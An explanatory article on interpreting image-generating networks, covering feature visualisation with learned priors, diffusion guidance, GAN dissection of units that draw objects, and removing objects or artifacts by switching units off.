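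The condition term, with ε₂, moves the code towards the chosen class. It uses the logarithm of the class's probability instead of its raw activation, which matters when classes look alike. Raising the activation for "hartebeest", an antelope, tends to raise the activation for "impala" as well. With only two classes, at activations of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.73. Adding 3 to both activations leaves it at 0.73, so only features that distinguish the two classes can raise it. For a hidden unit, the probability is calculated relative to the other units at the same position in the layer.

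The noise term, with ε₃, is meant to move the code from one type of picture to another. But the best pictures came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, which is almost no noise. The variety seems to come mainly from the prior term. With ε₁ at zero, a walk conditioned on "planetarium" stayed at one picture. With a small ε₁, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε₁, it drifted through generic pictures unrelated to planetariums. The researchers trained this version of the generator without noise, so R is not strictly a denoising autoencoder and the probability argument holds only loosely.

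Inception, a separate classifier used to measure quality, recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the generated pictures, compared with 76.1% of real ones. At 128 by 128 pixels, it did so for 54.8% of the generated pictures, compared with 10.1% of those from an earlier GAN that also takes a class as input. The gap is large, but pictures optimised for one classifier have some advantage when tested with another.

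The generated pictures were still much less varied than photographs. On a measure of similarity within a class, where lower means more varied, generated pictures scored 0.23 and real ones 0.10. The researchers also counted the classes that were more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet. At equal size, their method had 770 such classes out of 1,000 and the GAN had 847, so the gain in recognisability didn't bring more variety than the GAN's.

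For hidden units, the greater variety was useful in itself. Unit 196 in the fifth layer of AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, was known as a face detector. The walk produced human faces, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. Using this unit to add a face can therefore occasionally produce a house instead.

The method's name refers to the ability to swap one condition for another. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, the program drew different pictures for a red car and a blue car. It did badly on people and giraffes, which are not among the generator's training classes, and some pictures scored highly while showing nothing recognisable. In another experiment, the program filled a hidden patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph with part of an object from a chosen class, such as a volcano. An extra term that penalised differences from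 the surrounding pixels made the patch fit better. The program often matched local detail less well than Photoshop's fill tool, but in many cases it completed the object better.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) also describes an extension for controlling placement, which uses a segmentation network as the condition. The user supplies a map, for example of a building on grass under a blue sky, and the program searches for a picture that matches it. This sets the layout of a new scene, but it doesn't keep an existing scene fixed while one object changes.

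### Whether the detail comes from the unit

A better generator makes it harder to tell what the unit contributes. Suppose the two-pixel unit doesn't depend on the second pixel, so that a = 3x₁. A search over pixels doesn't change the second pixel, but the search over codes raises it from 2 to 2.6 in one step because this generator can't brighten one pixel without the other. Similarly, a generator trained on photographs of birds may add feathers and foliage for a unit that responds only to beaks.

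Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the generator constrains the pictures. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For the first classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They then used the original generator to make pictures for both kinds of output unit. The units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary classes mostly gave normal pictures.

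The researchers also tested why some classes never produced a standard view. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed the whole bus in a typical pose. When they moved such photographs into their own class and retrained the classifier, the new unit's pictures showed an entire bus with wheels and windows. They got similar results for four other classes.

These tests rule out the extreme case in which the generator alone determines the image, but they are weaker evidence about single details. Every unit tested was an output unit, and the alterations affected the whole photograph, so a strong signal reached the generator. Nobody checked whether, for a hidden unit that responds to a beak, the generator also adds feathers that aren't needed to activate the unit.

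*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes a later experiment in which a search using StyleGAN2 as the generator produced believable, slightly caricatured faces. Most changes to the weights of a single unit made no meaningful difference to the picture. Past a certain amount of damage, the search couldn't move away from the generator's default point. A viewer would presumably still see a plausible face, even though the unit contributed nothing to it.

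By 2019, Nguyen and colleagues themselves wrote that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures. In one of their own cases, they searched for pictures that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still included one, so the missing birds reflected how the network behaved and weren't an error by the generator. It seems safest to treat a generated picture as a hypothesis and test it on real photographs.

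### From conditions to guidance

Diffusion models also use the sum of a prior term and a condition term, where noise removal acts as the prior. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) added the gradient of a classifier for the desired class, a method they call classifier guidance and describe as a way to trade variety for quality. They reached an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

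Classifier guidance brought back the old problem of noise patterns that satisfy a classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that such guidance can amount to an attack on the classifier. Its own method uses no classifier and instead combines two estimates from diffusion models, one made with the class as input and one without. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) keeps the classifier but trains it to withstand such attacks, and human raters clearly preferred its pictures to those from ordinary classifier guidance.

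Another way to find what activates a unit is to search over words, as *DEXTER* does (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025). A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it, and the gradient from the classifier changes which words the language model picks. Over 30 classes, about 75% of the pictures activated the target on average, compared with 65% when the prompt was just the class name. Nearly all of the gain came from the 15 classes where the classifier relies on incidental features such as background. For classes that the classifier recognises by the object itself, the class name did almost as well as *DEXTER* (86% against 88%).

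Many units respond to things that have no name, however, which limits methods that rely on words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore guide a diffusion model directly with an internal activation s(x). They sample each picture x with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(β s(x)), where p(x) is the diffusion model's own distribution and β sets the strength of the guidance. They target features that a second network extracts from a layer of DINOv3, a recent vision model, rather than single units. For 100 random features, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures showed a common theme. The average was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a modern form of activation maximisation and 1.95 for a method that searches over prompts. The raters didn't score real photographs, which had beaten synthetic pictures in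 Borowski's experiments.

Zhou and colleagues also added guidance from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They kept the feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while raising the CLIP score from 4 to 41. The content of the pictures changed markedly, so very different pictures can activate one feature equally strongly. The text determines which one appears.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid a new search for every picture by training a network to arrange picture codes in two clusters, one for high activation of a target and one for low. To change a picture, they move its code towards one of the clusters and generate the result with a diffusion model. They tested this on seven regions of the human visual cortex, using a model to predict the brain's responses rather than taking new scans. Their edits lowered predicted activation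 more than an earlier method did in all seven regions, but raised it more in only three.

Even with better generators, it is still unclear how much of the detail comes from the unit and how much from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural pictures may be biased towards plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that affect the network's responses.

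## Finding the units that draw an object

To remove a tree or add a door by changing a generator's activations, an editor first has to know which units draw trees and doors. A middle layer of a Progressive GAN has 512 units, none of them labeled. In their 2018 dissection study, Bau and colleagues search for the units that draw an object in two stages. They first look for units that are active where the object appears in the generated image, then force units off and on to find a set that changes how much of the object the generator draws.

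### Matching a unit to an object

The program generates a picture, keeps the feature map of one unit and enlarges it to the size of the picture. Every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold belongs to the unit's region. The segmentation network then marks the pixels that show a certain class of object, such as trees, and the program compares the two regions by their intersection over union, or IoU:

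IoU = E|unit region ∩ object region| / E|unit region ∪ object region|

The vertical bars count pixels, and E averages the counts over many generated pictures. For example, if the unit's region has 60 pixels, the trees cover 100, and the two overlap in 40, then the union has 60 + 100 − 40 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 40/120 ≈ 0.33.

The formula averages the overlap and the union separately before dividing, so pictures without trees also affect the score. Suppose the same unit is active over 30 pixels of a second picture that has no trees. The total overlap is still 40, but the total union rises to 150, so the IoU falls to 0.27. A unit that is active everywhere therefore can't score well for trees just by covering all of them.

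The program computes the IoU for every pair of unit and class and labels each unit with its best match. The segmentation network in the 2018 study distinguishes 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so a unit can match the top of a sofa or the left side of a table. The original version of the method examined classifiers and used test pictures in which people had labelled the concepts, according to the review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*. Generated pictures have no labels, but a segmentation network can label as many as the researcher wants.

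A label counts only if the IoU is above 0.05 and the two regions agree on more than 75% of pixels. The IoU threshold is low enough that two regions of 100 pixels each meet it with an overlap of 10 pixels, because 10/190 is 0.053. The agreement threshold rules out false matches that the IoU threshold allows, such as a unit that is active everywhere. If ceilings fill 30% of the average picture, that unit has an IoU of 0.30 with them but agrees with the segmentation on only 30% of pixels.

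A unit with a low IoU can still be useful. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports an IoU of 0.32 for one tree unit in a church generator and only 0.07 for unit 43, which matches domes. Yet Bau and colleagues present unit 43 on their project page as one that draws domes. Its score may be low partly because the layer's grid is too coarse to follow the outline of a small dome, even if the unit is active in the right place.

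### Two ways to set the threshold

The threshold determines the size of a unit's region, and the 2018 and 2020 studies set it differently. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold for each pair of unit and class that gave the highest information quality ratio, I/H, computed on a separate set of pictures. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about whether a random pixel lies in the unit's region and whether it lies in the object's region. I is the mutual information, how much knowing one of these facts reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if the two regions are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

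Suppose the picture in the example has 400 pixels. Then 40 lie in both regions, 20 only in the unit's, 60 only in the trees and 280 in neither. This gives I = 0.10 bits and H = 1.32 bits, for a ratio of 0.08. A lower threshold might enlarge the unit's region to 120 pixels and the overlap to 80. The ratio would be 0.28/1.42, or about 0.19, so the program would choose the lower threshold. The IoU would also rise, from 0.33 to 80/140 = 0.57.

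In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues gave each unit one threshold for all classes, set so that the unit's activation exceeds it at 1% of positions across all pictures. This rule is simpler and closer to the original method for classifiers, which also used a fixed top fraction of each filter's activations. It also let them examine a classifier and a generator in the same way.

The fixed fraction also limits the IoU score. The unit's region covers 1% of the pixels on average, so the overlap can't be more than 1%, and the union can't be smaller than the object. An object that fills a tenth of the average picture therefore can't have an IoU above 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. The 2020 study discards matches below 0.04, so no unit can be labeled with an object that fills more than a quarter of the average picture.

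Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable. The airplane unit in the VGG-16 classifier has an IoU of 0.09 under the 2020 rule. Unit 65 in the third layer of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34 under the 2018 rule, but the higher score doesn't show that it is a better unit. Under the 2020 rule, it could score 0.34 only if tables filled less than 3% of the average picture.

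### What the matching found

The table unit is a good example of what Bau and colleagues hoped to find. The tables in its region differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and amount of clutter, so the unit doesn't simply correspond to a patch of brown or a certain kind of edge. It is one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that match tables or parts of tables, so an editor who switches off the best one leaves the other 30 active. Similarly, 65 units match sofas in the fourth layer of a living-room generator.

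Generators have units for different objects depending on the photographs they were trained on. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. Units for parts of objects are very common, and in the fourth layer of the living-room generator they outnumber units for whole objects.

The counts below, from Bau and colleagues, are for four layers of that generator. Many units share a concept, so the last column counts each concept once.

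| Layer | Units | Matching an object | Matching a part | Matching a material | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 41 |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 34 |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

In layers 4 and 7, nearly half of the units match something. Layer 7 has fewer object units than layer 4, but they make up a larger share of the layer (23% against 17%) because it has half as many units in total.

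The share of material units rises from 2% in layer 4 to 9% in layer 10, but layer 10 still has more object units than material units. Most of its 128 units have no label. The segmentation network in the 2018 study had no classes for edges or colours, so any units for them would be unlabelled.

The 2020 study of a kitchen generator found much the same pattern. Using the 1% rule, Bau and colleagues found the most object and part classes in layer 5. Of that layer's 512 units, 67 matched a concept: 19 matched objects, 41 parts, 6 colours and one a material. This is a much smaller share than in the living-room generator. The stricter rule may explain some of the difference, but the scene and the layer also differ.

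### Better-trained generators

Generators that produced better pictures had more units that matched an object. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of a bedroom generator, using the sliced Wasserstein distance to measure how much the pictures' statistics differed from those of real photographs (lower is better).

The basic version had a distance of 7.60 and 167 matching units in its fourth layer. The second version gave the discriminator information about how varied each batch of pictures was, which makes it easier to detect when a generator keeps drawing the same room. Its distance was 6.48, and it had 189 matching units. The third version also rescaled the activations at each position to a standard size, which makes training more stable. Its distance was 4.01, and it had 226 matching units.

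The number of different concepts rose from 24 to 34 with the first change, then stayed almost level at 33. The first change also reduced the units for whole objects from 74 to 55 and increased the units for parts from 84 to 128. A more realistic generator therefore doesn't necessarily help an editor find a unit that draws a whole bed.

During the training of one bedroom generator, both the number of matching units and their average IoU rose. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. That is plausible, but objects also become easier for the segmentation network to recognise as the pictures improve. Early in training, the pictures are small and blurred, so a unit may already be contributing to beds that the network can't recognise. Three versions of one generator are also too few to establish a general connection between quality and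 matching units.

### Checking the labels against people

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living-room generator. For each unit, the workers saw the pictures that activate it most, with the active patches highlighted, and described those patches in one or two words. Each unit received 5 to 9 descriptions, for a total of 3,728.

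For 201 units, at least half of the workers' descriptions agreed, with words such as "sofa", "fireplace" and "wicker". The program had a confident label for 154 of these units. It used the same word as the workers for 104 of them, and most of the other labels were slightly narrower or broader. For example, the program's label might be "ottoman" where the workers wrote "sofa", or "curtain" where they wrote "window". In a second round, workers rated the labels, and a majority accepted 149 of the program's 154.

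People rejected the five labels because they saw only the 20 pictures that activated each unit most, while the program used 1,000. One unit mostly highlights sofas in the top 20 pictures and ceilings in the larger sample, so people called it a sofa unit and the program called it a ceiling unit. Editing with this unit will probably affect both sofas and ceilings, much as the "dog" unit in Yosinski's classifier also responded to flowers.

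The check shows that the program's labels are usually right when people agree on what a unit does. It provides less information about the other 311 units, on which people didn't agree. In the counts above, 245 units in the fourth layer had a match, including about 90 that this test didn't cover. Some of those labels may be good ones for parts that are hard to describe in two words, and others may come from weak overlaps that happened to pass the 0.05 limit.

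### Errors in the segmentation

The program had no confident label for the other 47 of the 201 units that people named consistently. One of these units is active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The program can't name it because the segmentation network has no class for such bars. An editor who wanted to remove the bars would have to find the unit by looking through pictures.

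The segmentation network also makes mistakes with objects it has a class for. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU on ordinary photographs is 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the network outlines a table incorrectly, a unit that matches the actual table perfectly will get a mediocre score.

The segmentation network learned from real photographs, so it makes worse mistakes on distorted pictures. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues examined an older type of generator, a WGAN-GP trained on bedrooms. Some of its units were labeled as sky, ground or buildings, which bedrooms don't usually contain. The highlighted patches were distorted areas that the segmentation network had mislabeled.

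Their remedy is to filter the units by the realism of the pictures that activate them. For each unit, the program generates 200,000 pictures, keeps the 10,000 with the highest activation and compares them with 50,000 real photographs using FID. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed many of the false labels. But the right limit depends on the generator, so the researcher has to choose it again for each one.

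### When a window appears without its unit

Even a unit with a correct label may not be active every time the object appears. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues generated 800 pictures in which windows fill more than 5% of the area and 800 without such windows, then tried to distinguish the two groups using only the unit's highest activation in each picture. Predicting large windows whenever that activation exceeded 8.03 was right for 78.2% of the pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

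Unit 314 clearly has some connection with windows. But the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive, and switching off an inactive unit can't remove anything. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could also produce windows. Controlling windows therefore requires a set of units, and their individual IoU scores don't show which set works best.

### Measuring cause

The IoU also measures only overlap, not influence. To measure influence, Bau and colleagues force a set of units to zero in one run and to high values in another, then compare the two pictures. The average causal effect of the set U on an object class c is

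δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)],

where x_on is the picture with the units forced on, x_off is the picture with them forced off, and s is the share of the affected area that the segmentation network assigns to class c. E averages over pictures and positions. Because some objects are much rarer than others, Bau and colleagues divide the result by the object's usual share, E[s(x)].

For example, suppose trees fill 0.10 of the area normally, 0.30 when the units are on and 0.05 when they are off. The difference between on and off is 0.25, so the normalised effect is 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. A set of door units has the same normalised effect if doors fill 0.010 of the area normally, 0.035 when the units are on and still 0.010 when they are off: (0.035 − 0.010)/0.010 = 2.5.

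This number therefore combines a set's ability to add an object with its ability to remove one, which an editor may want to keep separate. In the tree example, forcing the units on contributes (0.30 − 0.10)/0.10 = 2.0 and forcing them off contributes 0.5, so the set is good at adding trees but removes only half of them. The door set adds doors but removes none. Switching units off can contribute at most 1, when the object is completely removed, while switching them on can contribute much more for a rare object.

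Bau and colleagues call the high value k and choose one for each pair of unit and class. It is the unit's average activation at positions where the object appears, weighted by how fully the object covers each position. For example, a unit that averages 6 where there are doors is set to 6, and one that averages 0.5 there is set to 0.5. Setting every unit at a position to its k tends to produce the object, and they then search for a small set of units that has most of this effect.

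### Searching for a set

Nobody can test all the sets. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20. Bau and colleagues therefore let units be partly in the set, which turns the choice into a problem that gradients can solve. Each unit gets a number α between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves it alone and 1 puts it fully under control. If r is the unit's ordinary activation, the two forced values are

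off: (1 − α) r
on: α k + (1 − α) r.

With r = 2, k = 6 and α = 0.5, the unit goes to 1 in the "off" run and to 4 in the "on" run. With α = 1, it would go to 0 and 6. The 512 values of α together form a mask, and the search looks for the mask with the lowest

−δ + λ‖α‖,

where δ is the average causal effect under the mask, ‖α‖ is the length of the list of α values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the program could put every unit in the set, including those that hardly matter.

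The program runs the altered activations through the rest of the generator and the resulting picture through the segmentation network. It then works backwards through both networks, as in the search over codes, but adjusts the values of α instead of the code to find one mask that works on all pictures.

The search starts each unit's α at its IoU with the object, divided by the highest IoU of any unit in the layer. If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.32, its α starts at 1, and a unit with an IoU of 0.16 starts at 0.5. The first stage thus gives the second a reasonable first guess. The search can then lower α for units that match trees but have no effect on them, or raise it for units that matter more than expected from their overlap.

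Most positions in a church picture are sky, grass or trees, where the generator won't draw a door whichever units are on, so training at random positions would provide little information about doors. Half of the training positions therefore already show the object, and the program tries to remove it there. The other half don't show it but would if every unit there were set to its k. For the final measurements, Bau and colleagues test removal on the whole picture and insertion at random positions, so that they don't test only where success is likely.

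A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and programs, contains the settings. By default, the program searches 10,000 pictures for places that already have the object. It searches another 10,000 for places where the object could be added, trying five positions in each picture. It keeps 1,000 places of each kind and goes through them ten times, updating the mask about 500 times in all. After each update, it sets any α below 0 to 0 and any α above 1 to 1. The penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the squared α values, instead of 0.005 times the length of the α vector. A unit with α = 1 therefore adds 0.005 to the penalty, and one with α = 0.5 adds 0.00125.

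This copy also appears to contain a mistake. The program forces units on at one position, but measures the added object at the position it had chosen for removal in a different picture. The two positions may often coincide for objects that tend to appear in the same part of every picture. When they don't, the program fails to measure much of what it added. If the published search used the same code, insertion influenced the choice of units less than the formula implies.

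Neither version of the penalty produces a short list of units by itself. The pressure on an α weakens as it gets smaller, so many units can end up with low but nonzero values. Bau and colleagues keep only the 20 units with the highest α. They use this arbitrary number for every object and generator so that the results are comparable, although some objects probably depend on more units than others.

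### Why overlap and cause give different lists

Bau and colleagues compared the tree units found by the search with those that had the highest IoU for trees, in a generator of church images. They switched off more and more units from each list, and switching off the units from the search removed more trees.

Suppose, for example, that the later layers draw a tree wherever 0.2a + 3b is at least 1, and units a and b both have an activation of 1 at the trees. Unit a is active only there, so it has a high IoU. Unit b is also active on hedges and lawns, so its IoU is lower. With both units on, the sum is 3.2. Switching off unit a lowers it to 3 and the tree stays, while switching off only unit b lowers it to 0.2 and the tree disappears. A ranking by IoU puts unit a first, but the search puts unit b first because it accounts for how the later layers use each unit.

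The search also evaluates the units together. If several units each supply enough signal for a tree, the tree disappears only when all of them are switched off. A ranking by IoU scores each unit alone, so it can fill the list with near copies of one unit and leave out another that the generator could use instead. These are likely explanations, but Bau and colleagues didn't test which of them explains the difference in the church generator.

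Their comparison somewhat favours the search, because the search adjusts the mask to change the amount of tree that the segmentation network detects, and the test measures the same amount with the same network. The search could therefore find a mask that makes trees harder for that network to recognise rather than removing them. Having to use one mask for every picture limits this, and the published examples do show the trees getting smaller and fewer. Unit b in the example has a more serious drawback for an editor. It is also active on hedges and lawns, so switching it off may change them too, and the formula doesn't penalise that.

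A unit's activation alone is a worse guide than either list. In a student project, *Analysis of GANs*, Gurnani and Wu marked windows or chairs in 50 generated pictures for each kind of scene and collected the units that were most often among the strongest there. When they used the ten most common units to add the same objects to other pictures, most attempts with chairs failed, and in restaurants none of the ten produced a chair. One of the restaurant units was active over a very wide area of the pictures, which the IoU would have penalised but a ranking by activation inside the marked area can't detect. The project was small and didn't test units from the full search on the same pictures, so the choice of units may not be the only reason for the failures.

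In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked tree units by IoU alone, without the causal search. Switching off the top 20 units still removed a little over half of the tree pixels.

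## Removing objects and flaws by switching units off

Three years before the dissection study, Radford, Metz and Chintala tried to stop a generator from drawing windows (*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2015). Their generator was a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel picture. They had trained it on about three million bedroom photographs.

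Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated pictures. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations of the second-highest convolutional layer, using activations inside the boxes as examples of windows and random ones from the same pictures as examples of everything else. The regression converts a weighted sum of the units' activations into a probability that the activations come from a window. They switched off all 200 units with positive weights, at all positions, and generated new pictures of bedrooms.

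The altered generator mostly stopped drawing windows. Some disappeared, and others turned into similar-looking objects, such as doors and mirrors. The layout of the rooms stayed much the same, but the pictures looked worse. Radford and colleagues published example images without counts, so it is unclear how many windows remained. Their rule for choosing units was also crude, because they switched off a unit with a weight of 0.01 just as they did one with a weight of 2. Many of the 200 units may have had little to do with windows, which could explain some of the lost quality.

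### Removing an object with 20 units

In the 2018 dissection study, Bau and colleagues switched off far fewer units. From the 512 units in one layer, they took the 20 that the causal search ranked highest for an object and set their feature maps to zero. Zero is the simplest value to use, though not always the most neutral. They used the same 20 units for every picture from a given generator.

In 1,000 random conference rooms, switching off the units for people, curtains or windows removed most of them. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser when their units were switched off, but rarely disappeared.

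Bau and colleagues then tried to remove windows from five kinds of scene, searching for the units separately in each generator. Windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference tables. Some only shrank, and some turned into paintings, much like the mirrors that replaced windows in the DCGAN bedrooms. The percentage removed can overstate how clean an edit is, because a window that becomes a painting counts as fully removed if the segmentation network only counts window pixels.

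"GAN Dissection" hypothesizes that an object is hard to remove when the generator has not learned that it is optional. Chairs are part of what defines a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. A generator that has hardly ever seen a windowless bedroom may be unable to draw one.

The fixed number of 20 units could also explain these results. The dining-room generator had 31 units for tables and their parts in a single layer. If the conference-room generator has a similar number, switching off 20 leaves some of them active. An object that appears in nearly every training photograph may also have more units than one that appears occasionally. The DCGAN experiment slightly supports this explanation, since windows mostly did disappear from bedrooms when 200 units were off, though that was a different and much weaker generator.

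One test would be to switch off more table units until the tables disappear. If the rest of the room stayed intact, the original limit would have come from switching off too few units. A stronger test would be to train several generators on conference rooms, with windows in 20%, 60% or all of the photographs, and switch off the same number of window units in each. If the hypothesis is right, windows should be harder to remove when more of the photographs contain them. The windows would have to be about the same size in each set, because otherwise their area would vary too. The dissection studies report neither test.

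### What appears behind a tree

Trees in church scenes are an intermediate case. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree units in the fourth layer and measured a 53.3% drop in tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered parts of a church.

Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed details of the building that the original picture didn't show. For example, suppose a later layer draws whichever material has the strongest signal at each position. Where a tree hides a wall, the signals might be 3 for leaves and 1 for wall, so the picture shows leaves. Switching off the tree units reduces the leaf signal to 0, and the wall appears even though its own signal hasn't changed.

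The wall signal could also have been 0 at that position. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, so they could extend the visible wall into the gap once the leaves are gone. Either process would produce a believable church. To tell them apart, someone would have to find activations at the tree's position that encode a detail the surrounding wall doesn't predict, such as an off-centre window.

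Bau and colleagues built a painting program with an eraser that sets the units to zero only where the user brushes, so the user can remove some trees and leave the others.

### Units that draw flaws

The same procedure can remove flaws, such as distorted patches that recur in many pictures. To find the units responsible, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and looked at the ten that activated each unit most. They marked a unit as faulty if its ten pictures had obvious flaws. Finding 20 faulty units among the 512 in the fourth layer took about ten minutes.

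Switching off these 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from the choice of units. Online workers also made 20,000 judgements comparing altered pictures with the originals. They found the repaired picture more realistic in 72.4% of cases, against 49.9% for random units. In their shorter 2019 account, Bau and colleagues report different figures for the experiment without explaining the difference. There the FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and workers preferred the repaired picture in 79.0% of cases. The relative fall in FID is similar, at 39% instead of 37%.

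Bau and colleagues calculated the FID from 10,000 pictures selected because the faulty units were highly active in them, and the workers probably judged pictures from the same selection. These results therefore don't describe the generator's ordinary output. If only one ordinary picture in ten has such a flaw, the repair hardly changes the other nine, and the FID of a random sample would improve much less. Bau and colleagues would need a comparison on unselected pictures to support their claim that this simple change beats the best GANs of the time.

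They also tried to find faulty units automatically, using the single-unit FID score that they used to filter out false labels. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were on the list made by eye. But FID measures any difference from the training photographs, not only flaws, so a unit that is active only in night scenes could score badly even if those scenes all look real. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found a possible example in a church generator. Unit 134 in the sixth layer had the fifth-worst score of 512, but the pictures that activated it looked natural.

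### Correcting flaws with a classifier

Tousi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise flaws. They first labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and found flaws in 16.8% of churches, 38.7% of faces and 40.9% of bedrooms. These shares reflect strict criteria, which counted a bedroom without a bed as flawed, as well as a face whose hair merged with the background. The GAN's own discriminator could not reliably separate flawed pictures from normal ones, because its scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

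Tousi and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 labelled pictures and some real photographs. For each flawed picture, they used a method called Grad-CAM to mark the regions that contributed most to the classifier's decision. They then compared these regions with each unit's active region and averaged the IoU over the flawed pictures to give every unit a defect score. This is the matching step of dissection with "flaw" as the object.

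Switching off the 20 units with the highest defect scores in the sixth layer removed some flaws, such as dark shadows, but not holes in walls or errors in texture. Several units can produce the same flaw, and the top 20 didn't include all the units that produce bad texture. The texture improved when the researchers instead switched off 15 texture units they had picked by hand.

Their final method works on every layer from the first to the sixth. In each layer it takes the 20% of units with the highest defect scores, about 100 out of 512, and weakens them:

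new activation = λ(1 − s) × old activation.

Here s is the unit's defect score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A unit with s = 1 is set to zero, while one with s = 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. This partial reduction is meant to preserve whatever else the unit contributes. Each layer receives the corrected activations from the one before, so a flaw is less likely to build up again.

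The table gives the FID for 1,000 pictures of each kind. Because the sets are small and the photographs differ, the numbers aren't comparable with those from the dissection study.

| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Flawed, random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Flawed, units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
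| Flawed, units with the highest defect scores off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Flawed, corrected layer by layer | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, unaltered | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Correcting layer by layer closes 94% of the gap between flawed and normal images of churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. Choosing units by their FID makes the faces worse than not correcting them.

People then relabelled 500 corrected pictures of each kind. They called 47% to 55% of them normal and judged 86% to 96% improved. Nearly half of the corrected churches still had a visible flaw, although their FID was almost as good as that of normal churches. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss flaws in individual ones.

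The correction also changed parts of pictures that had no flaws. In some portraits with a bad background, it removed the person's glasses. It turned one face to a different angle and changed the structure of one church while repairing its door. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned some unwanted associations, and they also blame the use of one list of units for every picture. They suggest applying the correction only inside the region that Grad-CAM marks in each picture, which largely protects the rest.

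The gain for StyleGAN2 was also small. On 100 flawed faces, the FID fell by about 4%, from 117.91 to 113.08, much the same as for the Progressive GAN's faces. StyleGAN2 adjusts its filters for every picture, which makes one fixed list of faulty units harder to justify, so the researchers had to score the units separately for each picture.

### Finding flaws without labels

Labelling thousands of pictures takes time, so two later methods look for unusual activations instead. Both work with neurons, where a neuron is a unit at one position of its feature map.

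Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, noticed that neurons in flawed regions often respond only to a narrow range of latent vectors. Their program changes one number of the latent vector at a time and records how far it can move in each direction before the neuron's activation reaches zero. It then calculates the curvature, which measures how sharply the activation peaks. An activation of 3 has a curvature of −3 if it reaches zero after one step in either direction, and −0.03 if it takes ten steps. The neuron's score is the average curvature over all the latent numbers.

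This score identified flawed pictures well, but switching off the highest-scoring units had mixed results. Jeong and colleagues took the 1,000 pictures with the most sharply peaked activations from each generator and weakened 100 units per layer, up to the fourth layer. A realism score, where higher is better, rose from 1.069 to 1.097 for StyleGAN2 faces and from 1.027 to 1.047 for cats, but fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for Progressive GAN bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. The researchers suggest that severe flaws need a more sophisticated correction. The bedroom and church results also show that removing units that reliably indicate flaws doesn't always improve the pictures.

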